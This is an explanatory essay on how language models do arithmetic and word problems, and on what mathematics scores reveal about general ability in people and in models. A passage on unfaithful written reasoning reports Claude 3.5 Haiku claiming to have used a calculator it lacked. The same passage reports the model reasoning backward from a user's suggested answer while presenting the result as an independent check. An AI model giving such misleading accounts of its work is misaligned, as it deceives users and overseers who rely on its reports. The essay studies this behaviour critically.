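*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how Llama3-8B adds multi-digit numbers, divides earlier work into studies that find heuristics and studies that find algorithms. In the second group, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark propose that models represent numbers along a spiral and add them roughly as one moves the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, 9 hours after 6 o'clock is 5 o'clock, which gives the last digit of 36 + 59. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions, so that a model handles the ones, tens and hundreds somewhat independently.

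These two accounts are more compatible than their labels make them sound. A rule for the last digit and a rough estimate of the size are both heuristics, but together they make a procedure that works for every sum if the estimate is good enough. The main difference is how dependable the procedure is. Nikankin and colleagues also note that Llama 3 reads a number such as 226 as a single fragment, which makes column arithmetic difficult, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

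### The same sum in a story

A model that answers 5 + 3 correctly might use entirely different internal mechanisms when the sum appears in a story about apples. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this on three Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using one-step problems written as bare arithmetic, word problems and computer code. The format affected the models' accuracy. Llama3-8B solved 97% of the multiplications when they were written as code, 75% as bare arithmetic and 65% as word problems.

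Even so, many of the neurons that mattered most were the same in all three formats. Switching off these shared neurons badly damaged the model's arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. When a model got a calculation right in one format but wrong as bare arithmetic, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications.

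Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit. The results fit that conclusion, but the percentages make the repair look more impressive than it is. The copied activity came from layer 16 onwards, and the correct answer was already readable from layer 19, so the researchers may largely have copied the answer. The study also did not alter the earlier layers or the attention heads. If a model has to understand that eating apples leaves fewer of them, it probably does so there.

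*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) examines this earlier stage using pairs of short problems with different operations, such as one about buying things that requires 5 + 3 and another that requires 11 − 7. In Llama3-8B, the operation appeared at the final position in layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18.

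When the researchers copied the model's state at layer 14 from the first problem into the second, the model became much more likely to answer 18, which is the first problem's operation applied to the second problem's numbers (11 + 7). The same thing happened when the first problem used the letters *x* and *y* instead of numbers, and when the two problems told unrelated stories. The model therefore represents the operation in a way that doesn't depend on the particular story or numbers.

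A solver that translates directly from keywords could have such a representation too. It would link "buys" to addition and "eats" to subtraction, then apply the operation to whatever numbers it found. The experiment shows that the model selects an operation before it calculates, but not that it represents who owns what.

### Working out which quantities matter

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found internal states that track more of a problem's structure. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, using only computer-generated problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. A typical problem lists facts about the number of classrooms in a school or backpacks in a classroom, in random order, and many of the facts are irrelevant to the question. To keep the arithmetic easy, the researchers made numbers start again from 0 after 22.

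The worked solutions in the training data included only necessary steps. In a small example, X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X, Y is X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The shortest solution calculates that X is 5 and Y is 7, and skips E. To write it, a solver has to determine from the start that E isn't needed.

The models solved 99% of new problems like those in training. A 12-layer model trained on solutions with at most 21 operations still solved 84% of problems that needed 32. Memorised templates can't explain this, because the longest training problems alone had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns. The models also rarely calculated anything unnecessary.

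Ye and colleagues then probed the models at the end of the question, before the models had written any of the solution. For problems as long as the longest in training, the probe predicted whether a quantity was needed with more than 99% accuracy, and it did worse on an untrained model. It also identified which quantities depended on which others, including those irrelevant to the question. The researchers see this as a possible early sign of general intelligence, since nothing in the training solutions required it. But the skill they found is sorting out dependencies in one kind of text, and they didn't test whether it helps with anything else.

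The models' mistakes give better evidence that they used this information. Sometimes a model calculated a quantity it didn't need. The probe correctly labeled those quantities "unnecessary" in only 17% to 49% of cases, while its accuracy for quantities in general was about 90% or more. The mistake was often already present in the model's internal state before it wrote a word. This is still a correlation, because the researchers read the states without changing them.

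The internal states that Ye and colleagues found closely resemble the pared-down model in Kintsch's account of human solvers. They are evidence against the view that a program that produces text one fragment at a time cannot represent a problem's structure. However, the problems came from a few rigid sentence patterns, and the researchers deliberately left out common-sense knowledge, such as that a candle gets shorter as it burns. The study therefore can't show whether a model represents the offcuts from Steve's planks.

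### When the answer depends on written steps

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next fragment of text. Ye and colleagues found that a 16-layer model solved longer problems than a 4-layer model twice its size. They could read quantities close to the question from early layers, but quantities several steps away only from later ones. A model that writes down an intermediate result can start again from the first layer with that result in the text.

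Cheng and colleagues measured which parts of solving a word problem improve when a model writes out its reasoning. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked models for the answer ($10), for only the expression 12 × (50/60), or for the value of an expression they were given. Across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 points on complete problems and 58.7 points on given expressions. It raised accuracy on writing the expression by only 17.6 points when the problem contained numbers and 6.7 points when it contained letters.

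Most of these models' failures without written reasoning were calculation errors. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why scores fall on altered problems like those in GSM-Symbolic. That seems doubtful, because the models in GSM-Symbolic did write out their reasoning, and arithmetic errors explained less than a third of the decline in the one model whose equations Mirzadeh and colleagues checked. Setup errors were also common. Without written reasoning, Llama3-8B found the right expression for only 45.7% of the problems with letters, and the largest model for 76.8%.

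The benefit of written reasoning is hard to measure because models often reason in writing even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting an answer without reasoning: asking for the final answer alone, and writing the opening of the answer for the model, then stopping it after at most 16 more tokens. When only asked, 29 open models still gave longer answers to 43% of GSM8K problems, and most of those answers contained reasoning.

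The choice of baseline makes a large difference. On MATH-500, written reasoning raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. In about one pair of models in five, which model gained more depended on the baseline. On GSM8K, stronger models gained less from written reasoning than weaker ones when the comparison was with requested answers, but more when it was with forced answers.

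The forced baseline better measures what a model can do without written steps, though it tests models in an unusual situation. Under it, the 29 open models averaged only about 24% on GSM8K, so most of their success on grade-school problems depended on writing. But Qwen4-Max lost only 6.1 points on a sample of 100 problems. The strongest models can apparently solve most elementary problems without writing anything down, so their high scores don't show how well they use written reasoning.

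### When written steps misreport the process

Even if a model needs written steps, they may not accurately record how it reached its answer. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though, the two did match. The model had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. It wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and its internal activity showed the same method.

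In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In the third, the user asked about the same cosine but said they had got a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported that the cosine was 0.8. To a reader, this looks like an independent calculation that confirms the user's answer.

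The researchers checked this explanation by changing the user's suggestion. In the cosine problem, the model changed its reasoning to reach whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, it reached 8 every time. The written steps were accurate when the model could do the calculation and misleading when it couldn't, though three chosen examples can't show how often either happens.

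Written reasoning is *unsound* if a step doesn't follow from what came before, and *unfaithful* if the steps aren't the ones that produced the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was sound but unfaithful, while a child who honestly writes down a mistaken calculation gives a faithful account of unsound reasoning.

A program can check soundness without looking inside the model, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou did with formal proofs. GPT-4.1 did far worse on proofs than on final answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, so the best models had closed that gap, at least on the easier proofs. On a harder set, only 6% of o4-mini's proofs were correct, compared with 22% for its larger relative o3, even though o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME.

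Even top models that did well on the proofs overall often used steps that they rejected when asked about each step alone. Writing a step and judging it apparently use processes that can give different results, much as Claude adds numbers differently from how it says it does. A sound proof is still valuable because a reader can check it. But someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem also needs the steps to reflect how the model reached its answer.

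### Do partial rules count against reasoning?

People also use shortcuts in arithmetic. An adult might add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and might reject 94 at a glance because 6 + 9 ends in 5. We would still say this person is reasoning. A pocket calculator follows an exact algorithm for every sum, but it doesn't reason. How a solver computes 36 + 59 is therefore weak evidence of whether it can reason.

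Partial rules matter more for reliability. A person who distrusts a shortcut can use column addition instead, and a model can do something similar by writing out the columns. A model that answers immediately depends on the partial rules to give the right answer enough support, and sometimes they don't. This is a good reason to doubt a model's unaided arithmetic with large numbers, but not to doubt its ability to decide which numbers to add.

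A situation model would help with that decision, and researchers could get better evidence for one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found that features for Texas became active, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This showed that the model had represented an unstated fact and that its answer depended on it.

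The two supermarket problems that psychologists use to study keywords would allow a similar test. Both contain the numbers 7 and 2 and the word "more", but wine is more expensive at Boni in the first and cheaper there in the second. Researchers could look for the internal state that differs between the problems and copy it from the first into the second. If the model's answer for four bottles then changed from 20 euros to 36, the copied state might represent the prices or only the instruction to add. To find out which, researchers could make the same change and ask where wine is cheaper, a question that needs no arithmetic. If that answer also changed, the model would be using a representation of the prices at the two shops.

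Even a model that passed might represent the kiwis correctly and still subtract Oliver's five small ones, because it habitually treats "smaller" as a cue to subtract. To get from "Dallas" to "Austin", Claude uses its knowledge that Dallas is in Texas along with a more direct link between the two words, so a single answer can depend on both a representation and a shortcut.

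## Mathematics and general ability in people: correlations and score gains

Children who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in other subjects and on intelligence tests, so a teacher who knows only that a new pupil is good at mathematics can reasonably guess that the pupil reasons well in general. There is much weaker evidence for making the same guess about a pupil, or a language model, whose mathematics score has just risen.

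### How closely mathematics and general ability go together

Some of the strongest evidence comes from England. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 children from a set of reasoning tests at age 11 to national examinations at 16. They combined the reasoning tests into one measure of general intelligence and compared it with examination results in 25 subjects. This measure accounted for 58.6% of the variation in mathematics results, the highest figure for any subject, compared with 48% for English and 18.1% for art and design.

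The share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when one can be predicted perfectly from the other. The correlation was therefore about 0.77 for mathematics. It was 0.81 for examination results as a whole. Of the pupils with average intelligence at 11, 58% later got at least five good passes, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of their peers) and 16% of those one standard deviation below.

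Most other studies find a weaker relationship. *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combined 680 studies with more than 370,000 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.41 between mathematics and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on past knowledge. Fluid intelligence therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in mathematics performance.

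The two results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Peng and colleagues counted only nonverbal tests, such as choosing the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. Deary and colleagues used a broader measure that, as Peng and colleagues point out, also draws on academic skills, which makes a high correlation with school results more likely. The 0.81 is also an estimate for underlying traits rather than individual test scores, which removes much of the random error that weakens ordinary correlations. The 0.41 from Peng and colleagues is more relevant to whether mathematics goes with reasoning that schools don't teach. It is also more relevant to elementary problems, since the English examinations covered much harder mathematics.

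### Word problems, memory and reading

Performance on word problems correlates with fluid intelligence slightly more strongly than performance on calculation does. Peng and colleagues found average correlations of 0.43 for word problems and 0.35 for calculation, and the difference remained after they adjusted for age, family background and the type of reasoning test. They suggest that building a situation model takes extra reasoning, which fits the experiments in which children could do a sum but not the story version of it. Fluid intelligence, as these tests measured it, still accounted for less than 20% of the variation in word-problem scores.

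Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, also correlates with success on word problems. *Mathematical Profile Test* (Karagiannakis and Noël, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which working memory correlated more strongly with word problems and calculation than with other number skills. This would be expected if people solve word problems the way Fletcher's program WORDPRO does, since they would have to remember Joe's three marbles while reading about the five from Tom.

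*The Association Between Arithmetic and Reading Performance in School* (Singer and Strasser, 2024) also found an average correlation of 0.55 between arithmetic and reading, across 68 samples with nearly 59,000 participants. The studies covered arithmetic in general, so the need to read word problems is probably not the main reason for the correlation. Good teaching, help at home and general ability can all improve performance in both subjects, and the correlation doesn't show how much each contributes.

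### What a correlation across people supports

A correlation lets us predict one score from another. Suppose mathematics and fluid intelligence correlate at 0.41, and a child's mathematics score is one standard deviation above average. The best guess is that the child's fluid intelligence is 0.41 standard deviations above average. On the usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is a score of about 106.

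The guess is much better for groups than for individuals. If we knew nothing about a child and guessed 100, our errors would have a standard deviation of 15 points. The mathematics score reduces this only to 15 × √(1 − 0.41²) = 13.7 points. With the correlation of 0.77 from England, the standard deviation would fall to about 9.6 points. That is a useful improvement, but many children could still be good at mathematics and only average at other reasoning.

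These predictions also assume that the child resembles the children in the study, including in how they learned mathematics. They are about differences between people, so we can't use them to predict how a child's other abilities would change if the child got better at mathematics, because that depends on why the scores are correlated.

### The general-factor model

The oldest statistical explanation is the psychologist Charles Spearman's, from 1904. As van der Ven and Gremmen summarise it, each test measures a general factor, which Spearman called *g*, and a factor specific to that test:

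score = loading × general ability + specific skill

All scores are in standard deviations from the average. A test's loading is how much its score rises when general ability is one standard deviation higher and the specific skill is the same. In the simplest version, specific skills, which include any luck on the day, are unrelated to general ability and to one another.

Suppose a mathematics test has a loading of 0.7 on general ability, and another test, such as one on finding patterns in shapes, has a loading of 0.6. If general ability is the only thing the two tests share, the correlation between them is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. General ability accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in mathematics scores and 0.6² = 36% of the variation in scores on the other test. The loadings are invented, but they give a correlation close to the average in Peng and colleagues' meta-analysis.

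Researchers can check the model with four or more tests. Suppose a third and fourth test have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5. The correlation between mathematics and the pattern test (0.42) times the correlation between the third and fourth tests (0.40) is 0.168. The correlation between mathematics and the third test (0.56) times the correlation between the pattern test and the fourth test (0.30) is also 0.168, because both products multiply the same four loadings. If these products differ for real correlations, one general factor isn't enough to explain them.

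Even if the model fits, it doesn't establish what the general factor is. Spearman considered whether it was general intelligence, the power of attention or a kind of mental energy, but according to van der Ven and Gremmen, he could never dismiss the idea that many unidentifiable factors were involved.

A more recent theory, mutualism, explains the correlations between abilities without an underlying general ability. In this theory, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops because each helps the others grow. For example, a child who reasons well learns mathematics faster, and learning mathematics exercises the child's reasoning. The two theories can predict similar correlations, but under mutualism an improvement in mathematics should eventually help other abilities, whereas in Spearman's model it need not.

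Peng and colleagues found some support for mutualism. In seven studies, mostly of children under 11, mathematics scores predicted fluid intelligence one to three years later, with a correlation of 0.24 after adjusting for the children's initial fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence also predicted later mathematics (0.21, from 30 studies). But a short test measures initial intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for the test score removes only part of the influence of initial intelligence. A child who was brighter than the first test indicated would tend to do well in mathematics at the start and on the second intelligence test, even if neither ability affected the other.

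### Levels and gains

A level is a score at one time, and a gain is a change in score. The correlation of 0.42 in the worked example is between levels. Gains can follow a different pattern, as the next table shows for three children whose mathematics scores rise by the same amount.

| What changes | Gain in mathematics | Gain on the other test |
|---|---|---|
| General ability rises by 1 standard deviation | 0.7 | 0.6 |
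| Coaching improves only the specific skill in mathematics | 0.7 | 0 |
| General ability rises by 0.5, and coaching adds 0.35 in mathematics | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Someone who sees only the mathematics scores can't tell these children apart. The second test distinguishes them, provided nothing else has affected it. More tests give better evidence, because a rise in general ability should raise scores on every test in proportion to its loading, whereas coaching should raise scores on the tests that resemble what the child practised.

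The example does not depend on a low correlation. If both loadings were 0.9, the correlation between levels would be 0.81, as high as the one Deary and colleagues found, and coaching could still raise mathematics alone.

### What more schooling improves

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for these patterns in 1,091 people born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at about age 11, in a survey of Scottish schoolchildren. At about 70, they took ten tests of memory, reasoning and speed, and reported how many years they had spent in full-time education.

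The researchers compared three explanations of the link between education and later scores, adjusting each for intelligence at age 11. In the first, education raised general ability, which raised all ten scores. In the second, it raised general ability and also had extra effects on particular tests. In the third, it directly affected scores on particular tests but not general ability. The third explanation fitted the data best. It linked education to seven of the tests, most strongly to one in which people listened to a story and recalled it.

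This supports the idea that education can improve test scores without improving general ability, but the result is not decisive. All three explanations fitted well by the usual standards, and in one alternative analysis the third was only marginally better than the second. The seven tests also included matrix reasoning, which Peng and colleagues describe as the most classic measure of fluid intelligence, so a "specific" effect can be an effect on reasoning. In this study, the effects across tests didn't follow the proportions that a rise in general ability would produce.

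Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that education might have raised general ability earlier in life and the effect might have faded by age 70. They also had no information on which subjects people studied, and none of the ten tests was a mathematics test. They cite a study of schoolchildren that is closer to the worked example. In that study, school quality affected scores in mathematics and English but was unrelated to processing speed, working memory and reasoning.

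Education raises scores on intelligence tests. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies with more than 600,000 participants. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate the benefit. The paper included only studies that used one of three methods to avoid this problem.

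| Method | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier intelligence | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| Policy change | People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| School entry date | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 |

One of the policy studies used a Norwegian reform that added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places. Men's scores when they entered military service rose by about 3.7 points for each extra year. Such reforms give good evidence of cause and effect because people didn't choose the extra schooling. The largest estimate, from school entry dates, is the least certain guide to lasting benefits because the review found no study of this kind that followed the children into adulthood.

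Scores also rose on tests of things that schools don't teach. In the studies of school entry dates, an extra year added 6.2 points on tests of taught material, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. In the policy studies, scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed rose by 2.3 points.

These findings are compatible with the Scottish study. An IQ score combines results from several tests, so it rises if education improves enough separate skills, even if general ability stays the same. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob write that they couldn't reliably determine whether general ability had improved, because the vast majority of their studies looked at individual tests. Their results do show that scores on reasoning tests can still change after a child starts school.

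They don't show that mathematics is responsible, because a year of school also includes reading, science, writing and a lot of practice at sitting still and answering questions. One study has traced a wider benefit to a single skill, reading. *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie, Bates and Plomin, 2014) followed 1,890 pairs of identical twins from age 7 to 16. Twins in a pair have the same genes and, in this sample, grew up in the same family, so neither genes nor family can explain why one twin reads better than the other.

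The twin who read better at one age tended to have the higher intelligence score later, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences in intelligence. This was true of nonverbal tests as well as verbal ones. Something else that happened to only one twin, such as an illness or a good teacher, could still have affected both abilities. But the study is a good reason not to assume that school skills never improve other abilities. The best way to test whether mathematics does is to teach it to some people and not to others.

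### Gains from taking the test again

People usually do better on an intelligence test the second time they take it, though they are unlikely to have become more intelligent in a few weeks. In 2007 Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier combined 64 studies of such gains, with almost 27,000 participants. They found that people improved most on the tests that depended least on general ability, the reverse of what would be expected if general ability had risen. After corrections for statistical error, the correlation between a test's loading on general ability and its score gain was −1.00.

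This is strong evidence that practice gains are mostly specific, but it can't completely rule out a small general improvement. Suppose general ability rises by 0.1 standard deviations, which adds 0.07 to a test with a loading of 0.7 and 0.06 to one with a loading of 0.6. If familiarity with the questions adds another 0.1 to the first test and 0.3 to the second, the total gains are 0.17 and 0.36. The test with the lower loading gains more, even though general ability has risen.

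### Inflated school test scores

Schools have much stronger reasons to raise scores than people who take a test twice do. Test-score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know. Daniel Koretz, an American researcher on educational testing, says it arises because a test covers only a sample of what pupils are taught. A mathematics test might use 40 questions to represent a year's work, which is reasonable as long as pupils would do about equally well on other questions. If teachers learn what tends to come up and concentrate on it, pupils can improve on the 40 questions without improving much on the rest of the year's work.

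Keyword rules can easily produce such a gain. If a state's test uses "more" only in problems that require addition, pupils who learn to add whenever they see the word will score higher, but they will still fail problems with inconsistent wording. Their gain would not extend even to other wordings of the same mathematics.

In 1991 Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues reported a test of this idea in a large American school district. When the district switched to a different standardised test, scores fell, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got to know the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of third graders, who scored about half a school year lower in mathematics than pupils had when it was the official test. The recovery therefore seems to have come largely from preparation for the new test, and similar preparation probably explains the earlier high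 scores on the old one.

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that there is little evidence for blaming score inflation on high stakes. He also objects that this study identified neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard for others to check. He criticises researchers who blame teaching to the test and rule out deliberate cheating by educators. His title refers to the implausibly many above-average results that American states reported in the 1980s, called the Lake Wobegon effect after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

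The dispute matters for school policy, because better security would stop cheating but not narrow teaching. It matters less for interpreting a score, because a gain from seeing the questions beforehand would be even weaker evidence of pupils' general ability than a gain from coaching.

Researchers can look for score inflation by comparing a state's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test that schools have little reason to prepare pupils for. According to Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), one indirect sign is that a state's pass mark corresponds to lower and lower scores on the national test over several years, even though the state has kept the same test and pass mark. Results on the state test must then be rising faster than on the national one. The difference doesn't prove inflation, because the two tests may cover different material and the state's schools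 may really have improved at what their own test covers.

### Coached and uncoached children

Coaching can make a good test misleading. For example, two children, Anna and Ben, both score 0.7 standard deviations above the average in mathematics. Anna has had ordinary lessons, while Ben has had coaching that raised his score by 0.7 standard deviations, so he would have scored at the average without it.

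The model's best estimate is that Anna's general ability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 standard deviations above average, and that she will score 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.29 standard deviations above average on the pattern test. Its best estimate for Ben is average on both. Their scores are equally accurate measures of how many problems they can solve, but Anna's advantage over the average child probably comes partly from general ability, while all of Ben's came from coaching.

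This would be hard to detect by recalculating the correlation. If a randomly chosen half of all children got the same coaching as Ben, the correlation between the two tests would fall only from 0.42 to 0.40. If every child got it, the correlation wouldn't change, because adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the differences between them. Mathematics scores would predict which children do better on the pattern test just as well as before. But anyone who used the old averages would conclude that the typical child's general ability had risen by 0.49 standard deviations, when it hadn't risen at all.

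A test can remain useful for comparing children with similar preparation even after it becomes useless for comparing them with earlier or less prepared children. Very effective coaching can make it less useful even among similarly prepared children, because their scores end up too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

Ben may have learned a lot of mathematics from the coaching. To find out, a teacher could give him new problems with unfamiliar wording. If he solves them, his gain in mathematics is real, but he might still be no better at finding patterns in shapes, and a teacher would have to test that separately. A language model trained on thousands of word problems is more like Ben than Anna. The correlations among children can be used to predict its other abilities only if scores are correlated in a similar way across models.

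## Mathematics and other abilities across language models: correlations

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and this correlation is even stronger across models than across people. In one large study, models that did well on GSM8K also tended to do well on questions about medicine, law and European history. Correlations like these can justify predicting a model's other abilities from its mathematics score, but only if the model resembles those in the study. They do not show why the scores are correlated.

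### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

Researchers begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Word problems | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 35 | 45 |
| B | 48 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 79 | 65 | 75 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 60 |

A few numbers are enough to reproduce most of this table. Suppose each model has a strength (−2 for A, −1 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D). Each test has a weight, the number of points its score rises when strength rises by one (10 for word problems, 8 for coding and 6 for history). Then each score is roughly

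test average + weight × strength

For model C this gives 70, 58 and 66, compared with actual scores of 72, 60 and 60. Principal component analysis finds the strengths and weights that minimize the total squared error. For this table, those are the ones just described, and they account for 94.8% of the variation around the test averages.

A second dimension accounts for the remaining variation. It separates C, which is better at word problems and coding than its overall strength suggests, from B, which is better at history than expected. So C can beat B by 24 points on word problems and only tie with it in history, even when one dimension accounts for nearly all the variation.

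Many studies use factor analysis instead, which is closer to Spearman's model because it separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. The two methods give somewhat different percentages for the same data, and the percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are included.

### The first studies

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. One factor accounted for 85% of the variation in 22 tests, whereas the general factor in people usually accounts for 40% to 50%. But 19 of the 22 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and scores on similar tests tend to correlate. Only one test was in mathematics, at college level, and it had the second-weakest link to the general factor. The models averaged 31% on it, and guessing gives 25%, so its scores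 revealed little about differences in mathematical skill.

A smaller study reached a different conclusion. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and the basic ability to predict text. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variation, but the largest accounted for only 33%. GSM8K and MATH both loaded strongly on the reasoning factor (0.96 and 0.86). A test of social bias and a test of common misconceptions did too, so "reasoning" may be too narrow a name. The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

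The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight, using a technique that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Ilić avoided such techniques because they make it mathematically impossible to find a general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover the full range of abilities.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covered 77 base models and a more varied set of tests, including GSM8K. The first dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. All the tests contributed to the first dimension, while the second gave most weight to mathematics and coding. Mathematics scores in this study therefore had a large general part and a smaller part shared mainly with coding.

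Ruan and colleagues also used the dimensions to predict how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks using only results from weaker models. Coding skill had a large weight in both predictions, but GSM8K had a notable weight in only one.

### What GSM8K scores went with

The most detailed figures for elementary mathematics come from Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models, removed 85% as too similar to others, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The table shows how closely GSM8K scores correlated with scores on most of the other tests.

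| Other test | Correlation with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Algebra, statistics and econometrics | 0.80 |
| Health and medicine | 0.75 |
| Law, ethics and philosophy | 0.73 |
| Miscellaneous facts | 0.71 |
| European history | 0.68 |
| High-school and elementary mathematics | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics (two separate sets) | 0.62 and 0.62 |
| Choosing the likeliest end of a passage | 0.58 |

GSM8K scores correlated slightly less with scores on two elementary mathematics tests than with scores on tests of medical knowledge. If GSM8K mainly measured mathematical skill, it should correlate more with the mathematics tests. Those tests had only 41 and 51 questions, and chance weakens the correlations of short tests. But the difference remains after the standard correction for this, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The corrected correlations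 are 0.67 and 0.72 for elementary mathematics and 0.77 for medical knowledge.

So among these models, GSM8K was more a rough measure of overall ability than a test of mathematics. That made it useful for prediction, but weakens any claim that the correlations came from mathematical reasoning in particular. The models were also much weaker than current ones, with half scoring below 9% on GSM8K.

Ilić and Gignac were cautious about calling the general factor "intelligence." Intelligence tests must use unfamiliar problems, and models train on so much text that their scores may reflect achievement (how much they have learned) instead. Ilić and Gignac also noted that all 12 tests relied on language.

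### Studies of newer models

Leading models have since outgrown GSM8K, so newer studies mostly use competition or research-level mathematics. Their results may not apply to elementary problems.

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which together give the expected score:

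expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means scores rise quickly as capability increases. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

A single number can summarise a model well only if benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found that they mostly do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. This measure ignores the size of the gaps between models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

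Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the index's data in which the first dimension accounted for about half of the variation. That is less than in most earlier studies, probably partly because the tests were more varied and included video questions and computer games. A mock version of the AIME had almost the same weight in this dimension (0.28) as graduate-level science questions (0.30), and a test of repairing real software had slightly less (0.23).

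Once the first dimension is removed, a weaker pattern remains. Models that score high on it do relatively well on tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on video questions and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI calls the pattern "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The pattern was only borderline significant, but another study gives it some support.

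Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, but two dimensions were enough to predict the missing ones about as well as possible. The first was general capability. The second had competition mathematics at one end and coding at the other, and four of the five models at the coding end were older versions of Claude. The two analyses differ on agentic tasks, though. In this study, web search, for example, fell at the same end as competition mathematics. A model's relative strength in advanced mathematics therefore seems partly separate from its overall capability, but it's unclear which other skills go with it.

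Mathematics and coding scores are correlated despite that small difference in emphasis. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report strong correlations between scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, and scores on both AIME and MATH-500.

### Size, release date and family resemblance

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, those with bigger feet are better at mathematics, because older pupils have bigger feet and know more mathematics. Size and training could similarly produce correlations between language models' abilities. The models in the 2023 leaderboard study had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters. Larger models with more training data tend to do better at almost everything, so mathematics and history scores would correlate even if neither skill helped the other.

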